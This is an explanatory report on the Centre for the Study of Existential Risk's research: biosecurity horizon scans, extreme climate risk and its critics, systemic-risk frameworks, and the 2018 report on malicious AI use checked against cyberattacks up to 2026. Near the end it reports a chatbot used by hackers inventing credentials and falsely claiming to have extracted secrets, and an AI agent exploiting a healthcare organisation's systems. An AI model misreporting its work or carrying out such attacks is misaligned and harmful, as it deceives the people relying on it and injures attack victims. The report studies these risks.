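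The scan's design also limited what it could achieve in Geneva. Wintle and colleagues had deliberately left policymakers out, and suggested that government representatives join a follow-up exercise to identify issues they could act on. The diplomats therefore received a list of topics, few of which included anything for the convention to decide. The presentation may have made some of them better informed, which would be useful but very hard to detect.

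### Two more exercises in 2019

The centre's researchers ran two further exercises in 2019, both with larger groups.

| | 2017 scan | UK biological security questions | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 41 | 38 |
| First list | 70 issues | 450 questions | 83 issues |
| Taken further | 34 issues | 173 questions | 41 issues |
| Final list | 20 issues | 80 questions | 20 issues |
| Workshop | November 2016 | July 2019, 35 people | October 2019, 25 people |

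The British government published a Biological Security Strategy in 2018 but did not specify the research needed to carry it out. The centre and the biosecurity group at St Catharine's College set out to identify that research. They invited 59 experts, and 41 accepted. These included a parliamentarian and officials from five government agencies, so some of the people who might use the results helped to write them.

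The participants consulted another 168 experts and collected 450 questions. Thirty-two of the participants then voted for the best tenth of the questions in each area they knew well. At the workshop, small groups rewrote the questions and graded them gold, silver or bronze. In a final session, everyone replaced eleven of the gold questions with eleven others, which left 80.

Each question was supposed to have a factual answer that realistic research could find, but some of the final 80 fall well short of this. One asks how to manage "information hazards", meaning knowledge that could cause harm if it spread. Kemp and colleagues admitted that groups like theirs tend to prefer general questions. They also had no specialist in laboratory safety, a serious gap for a study of biological accidents.

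Only 19 of the 80 questions came under bioengineering or deliberate misuse. Another 18 were about disease, and 15 were about invasive species, which threaten wildlife and farming much more than civilisation. In July 2019, months before Covid-19 was identified, the group asked how Britain could make a human quarantine work. None of its disease questions named coronaviruses, though four named influenza.

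In the second exercise, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) repeated the bioengineering scan with participants from six continents, half of them new. They also appointed devil's advocates, because ordinary forecasting methods are poor at spotting unlikely events with very large effects. Two participants had secret instructions to propose more speculative issues, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop.

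The two proposers put forward nine issues. Six reached the shortlist and four reached the final 20, to which two average participants would have contributed about one. But their ideas were only slightly less familiar than the shortlist as a whole, with 68 per cent of participants having heard of them, against 70 per cent.

Eleven of the final 20 issues had been outside the top 20 in the first round of scoring. Kemp and colleagues took this as evidence that discussion had changed participants' minds. It probably had, but 13 of the 38 participants could not attend the workshop, so some of the change in rankings may have come from having fewer voters.

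The new list included malicious uses of brain chemistry, farming uses of gene drives (genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population) and the influence of philanthropists on biology. The participants worried that private donors, on whom the centre itself depended, faced less scrutiny than public funders and could steer research without a public mandate.

By the time the second scan came out in May 2020, the Covid-19 pandemic had already tested one of the 2017 predictions. Many of the vaccines then in development used platforms built for influenza, Ebola or SARS. Participants in the first scan had picked the right technology but expected it to matter most after 2027. This kind of horizon scan is probably better at identifying important subjects than at predicting when they will matter. Kemp and colleagues planned to repeat their scan every three years and suggested systematically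 checking its accuracy, which would be the best way to test this.

### After Covid-19

The centre's staff working on biological risk changed more than their research topics did. By January 2025 CSER listed Wintle, Rhodes and Luke Kemp, who had led the two exercises in 2019, among its former staff. Their departures may have had nothing to do with Covid-19, because most research posts at the centre were fixed-term. The two senior researchers on biological risk who remained were Lalitha Sundaram, the synthetic biologist, and Freya Jephcott, who studies how health systems detect and respond to outbreaks.

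Charlotte Hammer, now one of the centre's assistant professors, joined them that month. She has worked for public health agencies, including those of Germany, Finland and the UK, and has been deployed with an international outbreak response network. According to the Healthcare Infection Society's *Dr Charlotte Hammer*, she was already studying early warning systems, and what makes an infection spread after it has jumped from animals to people, in another Cambridge unit. The centre therefore acquired much of its work on outbreak detection by hiring her.

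Hammer is especially interested in "cascading" risks, where several dangers interact. University of Cambridge's *What's causing so many disease outbreaks* (2026) gives her example of the Arctic. Thawing ground is exposing the carcasses of reindeer that died of anthrax, while melting ice and easier mining bring in more people. A visitor could catch anthrax there, fly home to New York and see a doctor who has no reason to suspect it. Anthrax does not pass from person to person, but an infection that did could reach several continents before anyone identified it.

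War is another of her examples. Injured soldiers' wounds in Ukraine are easily infected, and the soldiers often don't get the right drugs. Some then go to hospitals elsewhere in Europe, and may take drug-resistant bacteria with them.

In 2026 Hammer won funding from the Academy of Medical Sciences to study why outbreaks are more likely to start and grow in places affected by conflict, environmental damage or humanitarian crises. The research is meant to help health agencies decide where to put their staff, since they can't afford to monitor disease everywhere. Better monitoring also depends on governments reporting their findings honestly, and Hammer points out that they have little reason to do so if other countries respond with travel and trade bans.

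This research is valuable, but many other institutions do similar work. For example, *Operational research in infectious disease outbreak response* (Rosenthal, Stolow and colleagues, 2026) used the World Health Organization's published outbreak reports to examine research carried out during outbreaks. The researchers came from universities, the UK Health Security Agency and Médecins Sans Frontières, and the study was not the centre's. Engineered pandemics were a less common subject when the centre began studying them. The centre can add to research on natural outbreaks through its interest in how they combine with other crises, and Hammer's work makes good use of that interest.

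The University of Cambridge received £5.25 million for a programme on managing the risk of engineered pandemics, more than Templeton's two grants to CSER combined. The money went to the humanities research centre that first hosted CSER. The programme's team hoped to make it a central part of a new pandemic centre, for which they were still raising funds. At an event reported by the Centre for Science and Policy, Sundaram presented Cambridge's Centre for Pandemic Risk Management as a place where several disciplines would analyse risks and inform policy. Some of the work that CSER might once have done alone is now also done elsewhere in Cambridge, as happened with its AI work after 2016.

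### Where biology meets AI

AI came up in the centre's biological research from the beginning. In the 2017 scan, participants expected AI software to design and analyse experiments that technicians or robots would then carry out, so that biological engineering would need fewer specialist skills. By 2020 they were concerned about protein design. Machine learning was making it much easier to predict a protein's shape, and they thought that within five years it might help scientists design proteins for a chosen purpose. This could lead to new medicines, but also to weapons more lethal or more precisely targeted than existing ones. Kemp and colleagues suggested that a later exercise might study bioengineering and AI together.

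In 2026 the centre began a project in which Anthony Torres-Ruesta, a research associate, is studying the use of AI to prepare for and respond to epidemics. According to Wolfson College's *Dr Anthony Torres-Ruesta*, he is looking at fairness between countries and at dual use, the possibility that a helpful tool could also do harm. A system that predicts how a virus will mutate could help a vaccine maker keep up with it or help an attacker make it worse. A warning system trained mainly on data from rich countries could miss an outbreak in a poor one.

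Torres-Ruesta came to these questions from laboratory research. His doctorate in Singapore was on how the immune system contributes to disease when malaria parasites and alphaviruses, which mosquitoes often carry, infect the same host. He then worked on the country's response to Covid-19 and mpox, and the inequalities he saw during those emergencies persuaded him to move into global health. He later helped develop early warning methods at Finland's public health institute and advised Peru's delegation when the World Health Assembly adopted its pandemic agreement.

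That experience is useful for judging AI because an AI system's advice about a virus is dangerous mainly if it removes a real obstacle, and someone who has worked with viruses is more likely to know what the obstacles are. Torres-Ruesta intends to produce practical tools and policies for governing AI in health security. This work is AI governance, but a count of the centre's AI researchers by background would probably leave him out.

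## Climate catastrophe and global systemic risk

Hammer's interest in dangers that combine is part of the centre's wider research on global systemic risk, much of which concerns the climate. The founders put extreme climate change on their list in 2012. In 2022 Luke Kemp, who had led the 2019 biological exercises, published a paper on how bad it could get.

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked whether climate change could cause worldwide collapse or even human extinction. They did not predict either, but argued that scientists had hardly studied the possibility and proposed a way to do so. Most of the eleven authors worked outside the centre, and several were prominent climate scientists, such as Johan Rockström and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, which made the paper harder to dismiss as alarmism from another field.

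### Too little research on high warming

Kemp and colleagues defined "extreme" climate change as warming of 3 °C or more above pre-industrial levels by 2100. They gave several signs that scientists had neglected such warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had noted that few studies estimated the total damage from it. None of the IPCC's fourteen special reports dealt with catastrophic climate change. Of the 2,143 papers on climate and health in one review, only 189 had a dedicated discussion of the more extreme effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict.

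Other researchers had used software to count mentions of different levels of warming in IPCC reports. They found that warming of 3 °C and above came up less often than its likelihood would justify, and that attention had shifted over time towards 2 °C and below. Kemp co-authored one of these counts, so it is not independent support, though anyone can repeat it.

The explanation is partly political. Governments agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2 °C, so they wanted to know the effects of 1.5 °C and 2 °C of warming. Climate scientists also tend to avoid dramatic claims, and the IPCC works by consensus, which probably makes its reports even more cautious.

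Future warming would be uncertain even if future emissions were known. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the world by 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 °C to 4 °C. Kemp and colleagues stressed the upper end, and put the chance of more than 4.5 °C at 18 per cent. *Extinction of the human species*, a later review, treats the IPCC's narrower range as a sign that the hottest outcomes have become less likely, although feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost could still push temperatures up.

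One reason to study outcomes that will probably not happen is that some rules for making decisions require it. Under the minimax rule, for example, a government compares policies by the worst result each could produce, so someone must first work out what those results are. Kemp and colleagues also noted that research in 1983 on nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that could follow a nuclear war, strengthened public support for disarmament.

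### From heat to collapse

Kemp and colleagues expected most deaths from climate change to come from hunger, extreme weather, war and diseases carried by insects and other animals. Heat alone is unlikely to end a civilisation, and they were most concerned about these dangers happening together. For example, a cyclone might destroy a region's power lines just before a heat wave and leave people without cooling.

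Local climate damage could become a global crisis through the food supply. In the four largest maize-growing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7 per cent at 2 °C of warming to 86 per cent at 4 °C. Governments might reasonably respond by banning food exports to protect their own citizens, but this would raise prices in countries that rely on imports, where hunger could lead to unrest or war.

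Climate change could also make another disaster permanent. A country recovering from a nuclear war would need reliable harvests, which a hotter and less stable climate might prevent. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk, one that stays dormant until conditions change.

Kemp and colleagues found some support in history. Climate change played a part in the collapse or transformation of many earlier societies, and in all five great mass extinctions. But a small farming kingdom could not import grain from another continent, and they warned against drawing simple lessons from such cases. The evidence shows that climate can help bring down a society, but is of little use in estimating how often it would do so today.

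Kemp and colleagues estimate that by 2070 about 2 billion people could live in places where the average annual temperature is above 29 °C. Only 0.8 per cent of the Earth's land is that hot now, and about 30 million people live there, mainly in the Sahara and around the Gulf. The estimate combines a population forecast with the results of nine climate models. It uses the SSP3-7.0 scenario, which assumes fairly high emissions and fast population growth, so not all of the increase comes from warming.

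The 2 billion figure refers to people living in extreme heat, not to expected deaths. Kemp and colleagues also compared the areas projected to be hottest in 2070 with the countries that an index rated as politically fragile in 2021, and found a large overlap. Nobody knows which governments will be fragile in 2070, and the researchers acknowledged that the comparison was rough.

The research agenda has four parts. Scientists would study how the Earth behaves under extreme warming, including over centuries. They would trace how a changing climate could kill very large numbers of people, and examine what makes societies fragile, including their own responses to a crisis. Finally, they would combine the results in "integrated catastrophe assessments" that also cover dangers such as new weapons and volcanic eruptions. One suggested method is to adapt computer models built to understand the 2008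 financial crisis, use them to simulate a standard disaster, and see where shortages appear.

Kemp and colleagues asked the IPCC for a special report on the subject. They also suggested a "tail risk treaty" that would make governments' commitments stricter if early warning signs of abrupt change appeared.

They reserved "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of systems such as food, and called the loss of a tenth "global decimation". The centre's evidence to the House of Lords had set the threshold for global catastrophe at a tenth. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would therefore be a global catastrophe under the definition in the Lords evidence but not under theirs.

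### Which futures are plausible?

Two months later the same journal printed a reply by Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that scientists should study catastrophic outcomes, but denied that scientists were neglecting them. Roughly half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts referred to the highest-emission scenarios, which many experts now considered implausible. They also objected to SSP3-7.0, the scenario behind the 2 billion figure, because it assumes a world in 2100 that relies heavily on coal and has no climate policy.

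Burgess and colleagues preferred a scenario called SSP2-4.5 as a plausible high-emission future. Its likely effects are serious, but the researchers cited estimates that it would cost 2 to 15 per cent of the world's income in 2100. Even under a pessimistic economic forecast, income per person would more than double in most countries.

They also worried about what governments do when frightened. Predictions in the 1960s and 1970s that overpopulation would lead to disaster contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy. Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* describes this population control movement. In 2021 Sri Lanka's government, worried about pollution, abruptly banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, which contributed to an agricultural and economic crisis.

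In their *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues conceded that emissions as high as those in SSP3-7.0 looked unlikely. They argued that the world could still reach the same temperatures if the Earth responded more strongly than expected or emissions continued for longer. They also thought counting scenarios was the wrong test, because a researcher can use a high-emission scenario to estimate crop yields without asking whether hunger would lead to war.

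This is a good answer to the claim about neglect, but the concession weakens the 2 billion figure, which is better read as an illustration of a bad case than as a forecast. The two sides are closer on temperature than their tone suggests:

| Assumption about emissions | Warming by 2100 | Who gives the range |
|---|---|---|
| Current trajectory | 2.1 to 3.9 °C | Kemp and colleagues |
| Countries carry out their pledges for 2030 | 1.9 to 3.0 °C | Kemp and colleagues |
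| Countries meet all their long-term pledges | 1.7 to 2.6 °C | Kemp and colleagues |
| SSP2-4.5, a plausible high case | 2.1 to 3.5 °C | Burgess and colleagues |

Burgess and colleagues accept a range of warming that extends above 3 °C, where Kemp's "extreme" climate change begins. The two groups disagree much more about the effects of 3 °C of warming. Burgess and colleagues relied on economic estimates, which Kemp and colleagues considered a poor guide because the models behind them have well-known flaws. Kemp's team had no better estimate, which was partly why they called for more research.

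Kemp and colleagues also listed five layers at which things could go wrong: emissions, the Earth's response, the effects on people, the fragility of societies, and how people react. They calculated that if each layer has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and the layers are independent, the chance that all five avoid it is 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent, which leaves about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

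The arithmetic is right, and the example shows that small risks add up. But it can't tell us the size of this risk, because the 99 per cent is made up and the calculation assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. If two particular layers had to fail together, the same numbers would give one chance in 10,000. The true figure could be well above that, because the layers are not independent, as Kemp and colleagues pointed out.

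In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game* (2022), Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney-Varga supported research on extreme climate risks but feared that it might make people feel hopeless and do nothing. They wanted communities to help find solutions. Kemp and colleagues had already noted that studies of hopeful and fearful messages gave mixed results, and in their *Reply to Bhowmik et al.* (2022) they denied that studying extreme risks was in tension with democratic action on the climate.

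### From hazards to systems

*Climate Endgame* grew out of an older project at the centre. Most lists of global risks are organised by hazard, such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, and experts on one hazard seldom need to talk to experts on another. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) proposed sorting disasters instead by which critical system they would break, how the damage would spread around the world, and how people would fail to prevent or contain it.

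If an asteroid ten kilometres across hit the Earth, it would destroy everything nearby, but most of humanity would be far away. The global danger comes from dust, which would spread through the atmosphere and block sunlight, so crops would fail and people would starve. The critical system is therefore food, and the harm spreads through the air. The human failures are not deflecting the asteroid and not preparing another way to feed people.

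A huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could also darken the sky and ruin harvests, so asteroid and nuclear specialists, who might never meet, both have a reason to care about growing food without sunlight. Deflecting asteroids helps with only one of the three dangers. Avin and colleagues added that this does not automatically make the food research a better use of money, because that also depends on its cost, its chance of success and the probability of each disaster.

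The paper charts only the first two parts of the scheme, because sorting disasters by the human failures behind them would produce too many categories. For example, a pandemic that began because a government neglected animal health may spread exactly like one that escaped from a laboratory, but preventing the first requires more vets, while preventing the second requires better laboratory rules, training and inspection.

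When Avin and colleagues republished the paper in 2024, an accompanying note said the scheme had provided a framework for much of the centre's research. The note appeared in the centre's own anthology, but later work supports it. For instance, Avin and Kemp helped Beard, Holt and colleagues write *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, which dealt with the indirect and systemic effects of warming before *Climate Endgame* did.

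In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025), Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues tried to explain why the world is fragile, which a classification does not do. Kemp, Sundaram and Ó hÉigeartaigh were among the twelve authors, and the Grantham Foundation supported two of the team.

Arnscheidt and colleagues start from the idea that a hazard is only part of a risk. The container ship Ever Given, which got stuck in the Suez Canal in March 2021, was a small hazard, but it cost billions of dollars in lost trade. They would call world trade's heavy dependence on one canal a "vulnerability", because that weakness existed before the ship got stuck. They would call the spread of delays from port to port "amplification", because it increased the harm afterwards.

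They picture the world as a ball resting in a valley. After a small push, it rolls back. A harder push sends it over the ridge, and it rolls down into another valley without any more pushing. The hazard is the push, and a vulnerable world is one in a shallow valley with a steep drop on the other side. A society that collapses may therefore end up far worse off than the original shock alone could have made it, and may find it very hard to recover.

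The last part of their framework is latent risk, which they take from Kemp's earlier work. For example, a government could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and nobody would notice the danger this created while the spraying continued. If a war stopped the spraying, the warming it had hidden would arrive quickly.

Arnscheidt and colleagues think the world has become more vulnerable, for three reasons. Countries are more closely connected. Air travel, which spreads disease, grew from 2 billion passengers a year in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019. The world also has less variety, relying heavily on a few kinds of grain, grown in a few countries and traded by a few companies. And most people now depend for their food on fertilisers and machinery that they could not replace if industry stopped.

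Connections also protect people, because a country with a bad harvest can buy food from one with a good harvest. Arnscheidt and colleagues compare this to tying together 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Each ladder becomes less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all do. The comparison clearly explains how the world could become safer from small shocks and more exposed to large ones, but it does not establish that this has happened. Neither Covid-19 nor the 2008 financial crisis caused a global collapse, which suggests some resilience, although both were far smaller than the disasters the paper is about.

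The framework also gives no probabilities, so a government cannot use it to decide whether to spend its next million pounds on food reserves or pandemic monitoring. The authors admit that blaming "the system" can hide the fact that particular governments and companies create most of the hazards, often because they profit from them.

Arnscheidt and colleagues treat AI as a hazard that arises inside the global system. They think it could contribute to a catastrophe long before it matches human abilities in general, for example by destabilising economies or making biological attacks easier. They recommend looking for points where a small intervention has a large effect, and for AI they give the example of controlling access to computing power. Amadae cites similar links in arguing that risks should be studied together.

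### Volcanoes and bonds

Research on volcanoes shows what a focus on vulnerability can add. People who study extinction have mostly worried about super-eruptions, which are very rare. In 2021 Lara Mani, who later worked with Arnscheidt on the systemic paper, and two colleagues drew attention to smaller, more frequent eruptions. Important infrastructure is clustered near some active volcanoes, so a moderate eruption there could disrupt trade or communications around the world, and a government that ranked volcanoes only by size would prepare for the wrong ones.

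That research is useful even if no volcano ever threatens civilisation, since moving a cable or planning another shipping route also helps in ordinary emergencies. It is harder to show that a moderate eruption could kill a tenth of humanity, because so many deaths would require a long chain of further failures.

Cambridge has also tried to reduce the climate hazard through investors. An investor who buys a new bond from an oil company lends it money, whereas the money for an existing share goes to the previous owner. According to Net Zero Investor's *University of Cambridge announces new global bond index* (2025), academics estimate that about 90 per cent of new capital for fossil fuels comes from debt. Funds that follow a bond index automatically lend to the companies in it, so the choice of companies affects where the funds' money goes.

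Ellen Quigley, a researcher in Cambridge's Department of Land Economy, made the case for an index that favours companies phasing down fossil fuels. The university announced the index in April 2025, with Bloomberg as the provider. Inclusion depends on a company's conduct rather than its industry, so an oil company could qualify if it stopped expanding and cut back in line with the Paris Agreement. Portfolio Adviser's *University of Cambridge to develop first global bond index* reported that the university expected to invest some of its own money in products based on it. The university credits the project to Land Economy and Jesus College, so it should not count as the centre's work.

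### A challenge to the field

The move towards systems was also a criticism of how researchers had studied existential risk. Kemp made this criticism openly with Carla Zoe Cremer, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they considered the original and most influential one in the field.

They described it as a combination of three beliefs. Transhumanists think that technology could turn humans into something better. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, and count creating a happy life as a gain like any other. Strong longtermists think that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future. Someone who holds all three beliefs may conclude that the worst thing about extinction is the loss of an enormous, technologically advanced future.

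One fairly low estimate is that 10 million billion people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 billion lives on average, more than the number alive today. Cremer and Kemp objected that nobody can measure such small changes in probability, and that the huge number of possible future people outweighs everything else in the calculation.

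They also thought the approach distorted the choice of risks, because researchers who ask which single hazard could kill everyone will favour dangers where few facts limit speculation. Cremer and Kemp gave AI as an example and contrasted it with climate change, for which there is much more data. They thought it naive to ask whether climate change "is" an existential risk, and better to ask how much it adds to the total chance of extinction, given the state of the rest of the world at the time.

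This part of the paper is now partly out of date, because AI systems can do much more than they could in 2021 and the evidence about them is no longer so thin. But Cremer and Kemp were not arguing that AI was safe. They complained that people who considered it the greatest danger still recommended research on building it safely, and seldom discussed stopping or delaying it. They saw broadening the field as compatible with a tougher approach to AI.

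Cremer and Kemp worried that some measures to prevent a catastrophe might do more harm than the catastrophe itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop anyone making a weapon of mass destruction. Although Bostrom's defenders can reply that this was a thought experiment, Cremer and Kemp noted that it came with policy recommendations. They proposed letting more people decide, through surveys and citizens' assemblies, and bringing researchers with different backgrounds and values into the field.

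In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent the paper's publication because they feared it would offend funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. Cremer named nobody, so outsiders cannot check the account. Several grantmakers, including one from Open Philanthropy, replied publicly that they would not punish such criticism, and some offered to fund more of it. Their replies are reassuring about the funders, but they do not show that researchers' fears were unfounded.

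Others criticised the argument itself. One reader thought that Cremer and Kemp had covered too much and asserted more than they proved. The reader complained that they had dismissed the idea of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones without presenting the case for it, and had ignored an obvious difficulty for democracy, that future generations cannot vote. Another commenter pointed out that people with many different values, not only transhumanists and total utilitarians, could agree that the future matters a great deal.

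The last two objections are strong. An assembly of living citizens may represent living people better than a few philosophers do, but it has the same trouble speaking for people who do not exist yet. The field's founders can hold unusual beliefs and still be right that extinction would be terrible. The criticism of how researchers choose and assess risks is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's views about utopia.

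Kemp took a risk by publishing the paper, which named Tallinn and Elon Musk, one of the centre's advisers, as examples of the field's wealthy supporters. The centre does not seem to have penalised the paper for this, since its researchers put it near the front of their 2024 anthology.

In the preceding chapter, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) described the argument's history. The title comes from Bostrom, who called past disasters mere ripples because humanity recovered from them. They traced the idea of human extinction back to the nineteenth century, after the zoologist Georges Cuvier had convinced scientists that species could die out. Novelists such as Mary Shelley took up the idea early. Scientists worried about nuclear weapons founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945 and the Pugwash conferences in 1957.

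Beard and Torres divide the modern field into three waves. The first, in the early 2000s, had a transhumanist outlook. The second grew with effective altruism after 2009 and focused on the value of the long-term future. The third draws on environmental science, disaster research and public policy, and focuses more on global systems than on ethics. Beard and Torres count the 2018 classification among the third wave's key sources.

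Both had worked on the centre's climate framework, and their history deserves some suspicion because it ends with their own approach. However, they did not claim that one wave had replaced another, and they noted that many researchers had moved between waves. At the centre, for instance, Avin was the lead author of the 2018 classification and also worked on AI.

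## The 2018 report on the malicious use of AI

Avin worked mainly on classifying catastrophes at the centre in 2017, but that February he and Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute co-chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford on "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Their institutes organised it with CFI. The 36 participants included Tallinn and specialists in computer security, drones and autonomous weapons. They discussed possible attacks and defences on the first day, and a smaller group voted the next day on which defences looked useful and achievable.

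A year later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report of about 100 pages based on the workshop and further research. Its 26 authors are listed in order of contribution, with Brundage first and Avin second. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Beard and Belfield, also from the centre, are sixteenth to eighteenth. Beard and Belfield are not listed as workshop participants, so they probably joined at the writing stage.

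Seven authors came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and three from OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Others worked for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, and several universities. The Cambridge centre supplied one of the two lead authors but fewer authors overall than Oxford. The Future of Life Institute paid for part of the work, possibly from the grant it had awarded jointly to the Oxford and Cambridge centres in 2015.

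CSER's website lists *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* as a peer-reviewed paper. Brundage and colleagues described a less formal process, in which they sent a draft to everyone who had attended the workshop and to some other experts.

### How AI changes an attack

Brundage and colleagues began with six properties of AI that matter for security:

- AI is dual-use. Software that finds flaws in a program helps both the owner who wants to fix them and the thief who wants to exploit them.
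- It is often efficient and scalable. Once trained, a system may do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and extra computers or copies let it do the task many more times.
- It can exceed human ability, as it already had at chess and Go.
- It can let attackers stay anonymous and feel more distant from their victims.
- It spreads quickly, because researchers publish their methods and often their code.
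- It has weaknesses of its own. Changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign can make an AI system mistake it for something else.

They concluded that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and alter the typical character of attacks.

The report's main example of an expanding threat was spear phishing. In ordinary phishing, a criminal sends the same fraudulent message to many people. A spear phisher researches one victim and poses as a friend or colleague, which works better but takes skilled labour. If each message took two hours to prepare and fooled one person in ten, a criminal working 40 hours a week would send 20 messages and fool two people. With software that prepared equally good messages in a minute each, the criminal would fool 240 people a week, and could target people who had not been worth two hours' work.

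By 2018, researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already built a system that sent users links in tweets written to suit each user's interests, and many users clicked on them.

AI could create new threats by doing things that few or no people can do, such as imitating a stranger's voice convincingly or steering every drone in a large swarm. Attackers could also exploit AI's weaknesses. If thousands of driverless cars run the same software, one trick might crash many of them at once.

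Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks to change in character, becoming more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. This change overlaps with the other two. Spear phishing, for example, involves both the expansion of an existing threat and finer targeting. The scheme is more useful for thinking through a particular attack than for sorting attacks into types.

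They then applied it to three kinds of security:

| Domain | What AI might add | Defences they discussed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Automated hacking and spear phishing | Spam filters, rewards for reporting flaws, automatic detection | Many people and organisations don't take basic precautions |
| Physical | Drones and robots that attack without a pilot | Rules for manufacturers and sellers, no-fly zones, radar, nets | Equipment is too expensive to protect every crowded place |
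| Political | Mass surveillance, faked video, personalised propaganda | Detecting forgeries, proving that recordings are genuine, action by online platforms | Little of this restrains an authoritarian government |

The report illustrates each domain with short stories. In the political one, a man called Avinash writes angry posts about corruption and buys smoke bombs for a protest. A police officer arrests him because a prediction system has flagged him, and tells him he can't argue with 99.9 per cent accuracy. Avinash could dispute this, because in a city of 10 million people with 1,000 real plotters, a system that judged 99.9 per cent of each group correctly would flag 999 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people.

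### The WannaLaugh scenario

The most ambitious story is about ransomware, software that locks people's data until they pay. Software companies test programs by "fuzzing", or feeding them many different inputs to see which ones cause a failure. In the story, engineers add neural networks that pick out the states of a program worth exploring, much as the Go-playing system AlphaGo picks out promising positions. Large companies and parts of some Western governments use the method to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

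After a year or two, organised crime groups in eastern Europe also adopt the method. They release ransomware called WannaLaugh and keep updating it to exploit dozens of newly discovered flaws. Fully updated computers mostly resist it, but most older phones, laptops and other internet-connected devices do not. WannaLaugh infects a device on a Wi-Fi network and waits for other vulnerable devices to join. It spreads to hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each in bitcoin.

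Updates to several operating systems and browsers make healthy computers search for infected ones, break into them and remove WannaLaugh. The updates stop the epidemic but ruin millions more devices. Heating, ventilation and lighting systems fail around the world.

The criminals in this story invent very little. They benefit because AI is dual-use and spreads quickly, and because most of their victims' devices are out of date. Brundage and colleagues expected that in reality, too, governments and major corporations would get good defences first, while individuals, small firms and poorer countries would depend on protection built into ordinary products.

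### The recommendations

Brundage and colleagues made four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously and warn the relevant people when they can foresee harm. The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security. More groups should join the discussion, including civil society organizations, businesses and the general public.

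These recommendations are hard to disagree with, but it would also be hard to tell whether anyone had followed them. Brundage and colleagues mainly wanted to draw attention to the subject and avoided detailed proposals that might prove unworkable.

Their list of topics for further research was more specific. One idea was to assess the risks of some AI research before publishing it, as biologists sometimes do with theirs. Another was "central access", in which a company lets customers use an AI system over the internet without giving them the system itself. The company can then cut off a customer who misuses it. Brundage and colleagues asked how long this would keep working as computing power improved and more people could use AI tools for themselves.

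### Cyberattacks up to 2026

Brundage and colleagues considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, or by early 2023. When the report came out, Ó hÉigeartaigh said in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* that it described how the world might look in "the next five to ten years", which extends the forecast period to 2028.

The central forecast about cyberattacks came true, but after the shorter deadline. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, and they thought the first would come soon. By 2025 hackers were trying to use it, but that November ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, described Google research that found the existing tools were still being tested and not very successful. Anthropic also admitted that its chatbot had made up usernames and passwords, and had claimed to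 have extracted secret information that was actually public.

A year later, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The security company CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the hacker chose the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's systems handled database queries.

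The NCSC found that AI made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, which is what Brundage and colleagues meant by the expansion of an existing threat. The researchers were also right about how AI would spread, since attackers were using cheap models that anyone can download.

There was much less evidence of new kinds of attack. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that, according to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and the tools gave them no capability beyond what a typical attacker could already get. Organisations could have prevented nearly all the incidents by following standard advice. This judgement may not last, though. The NCSC warned in a December blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in the most advanced models had changed the risks for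 every organisation.

The forecast that attacks would become more finely targeted and harder to trace has been less accurate. The new tools try everything a target has connected to the internet, which makes them easy to detect. But some analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, which makes it harder for investigators to identify them by their tools.

Many of the attackers' tools began as software for "red teaming", in which an organisation has friendly experts attack its own systems to find the flaws. Brundage and colleagues had given red teaming as their example of a good practice for AI developers to adopt. It still is one, but criminals have taken over tools made for defenders, as they did in the WannaLaugh story. One of these, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October 2026. Big institutions are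 evidently not as well protected as Brundage and colleagues had hoped.

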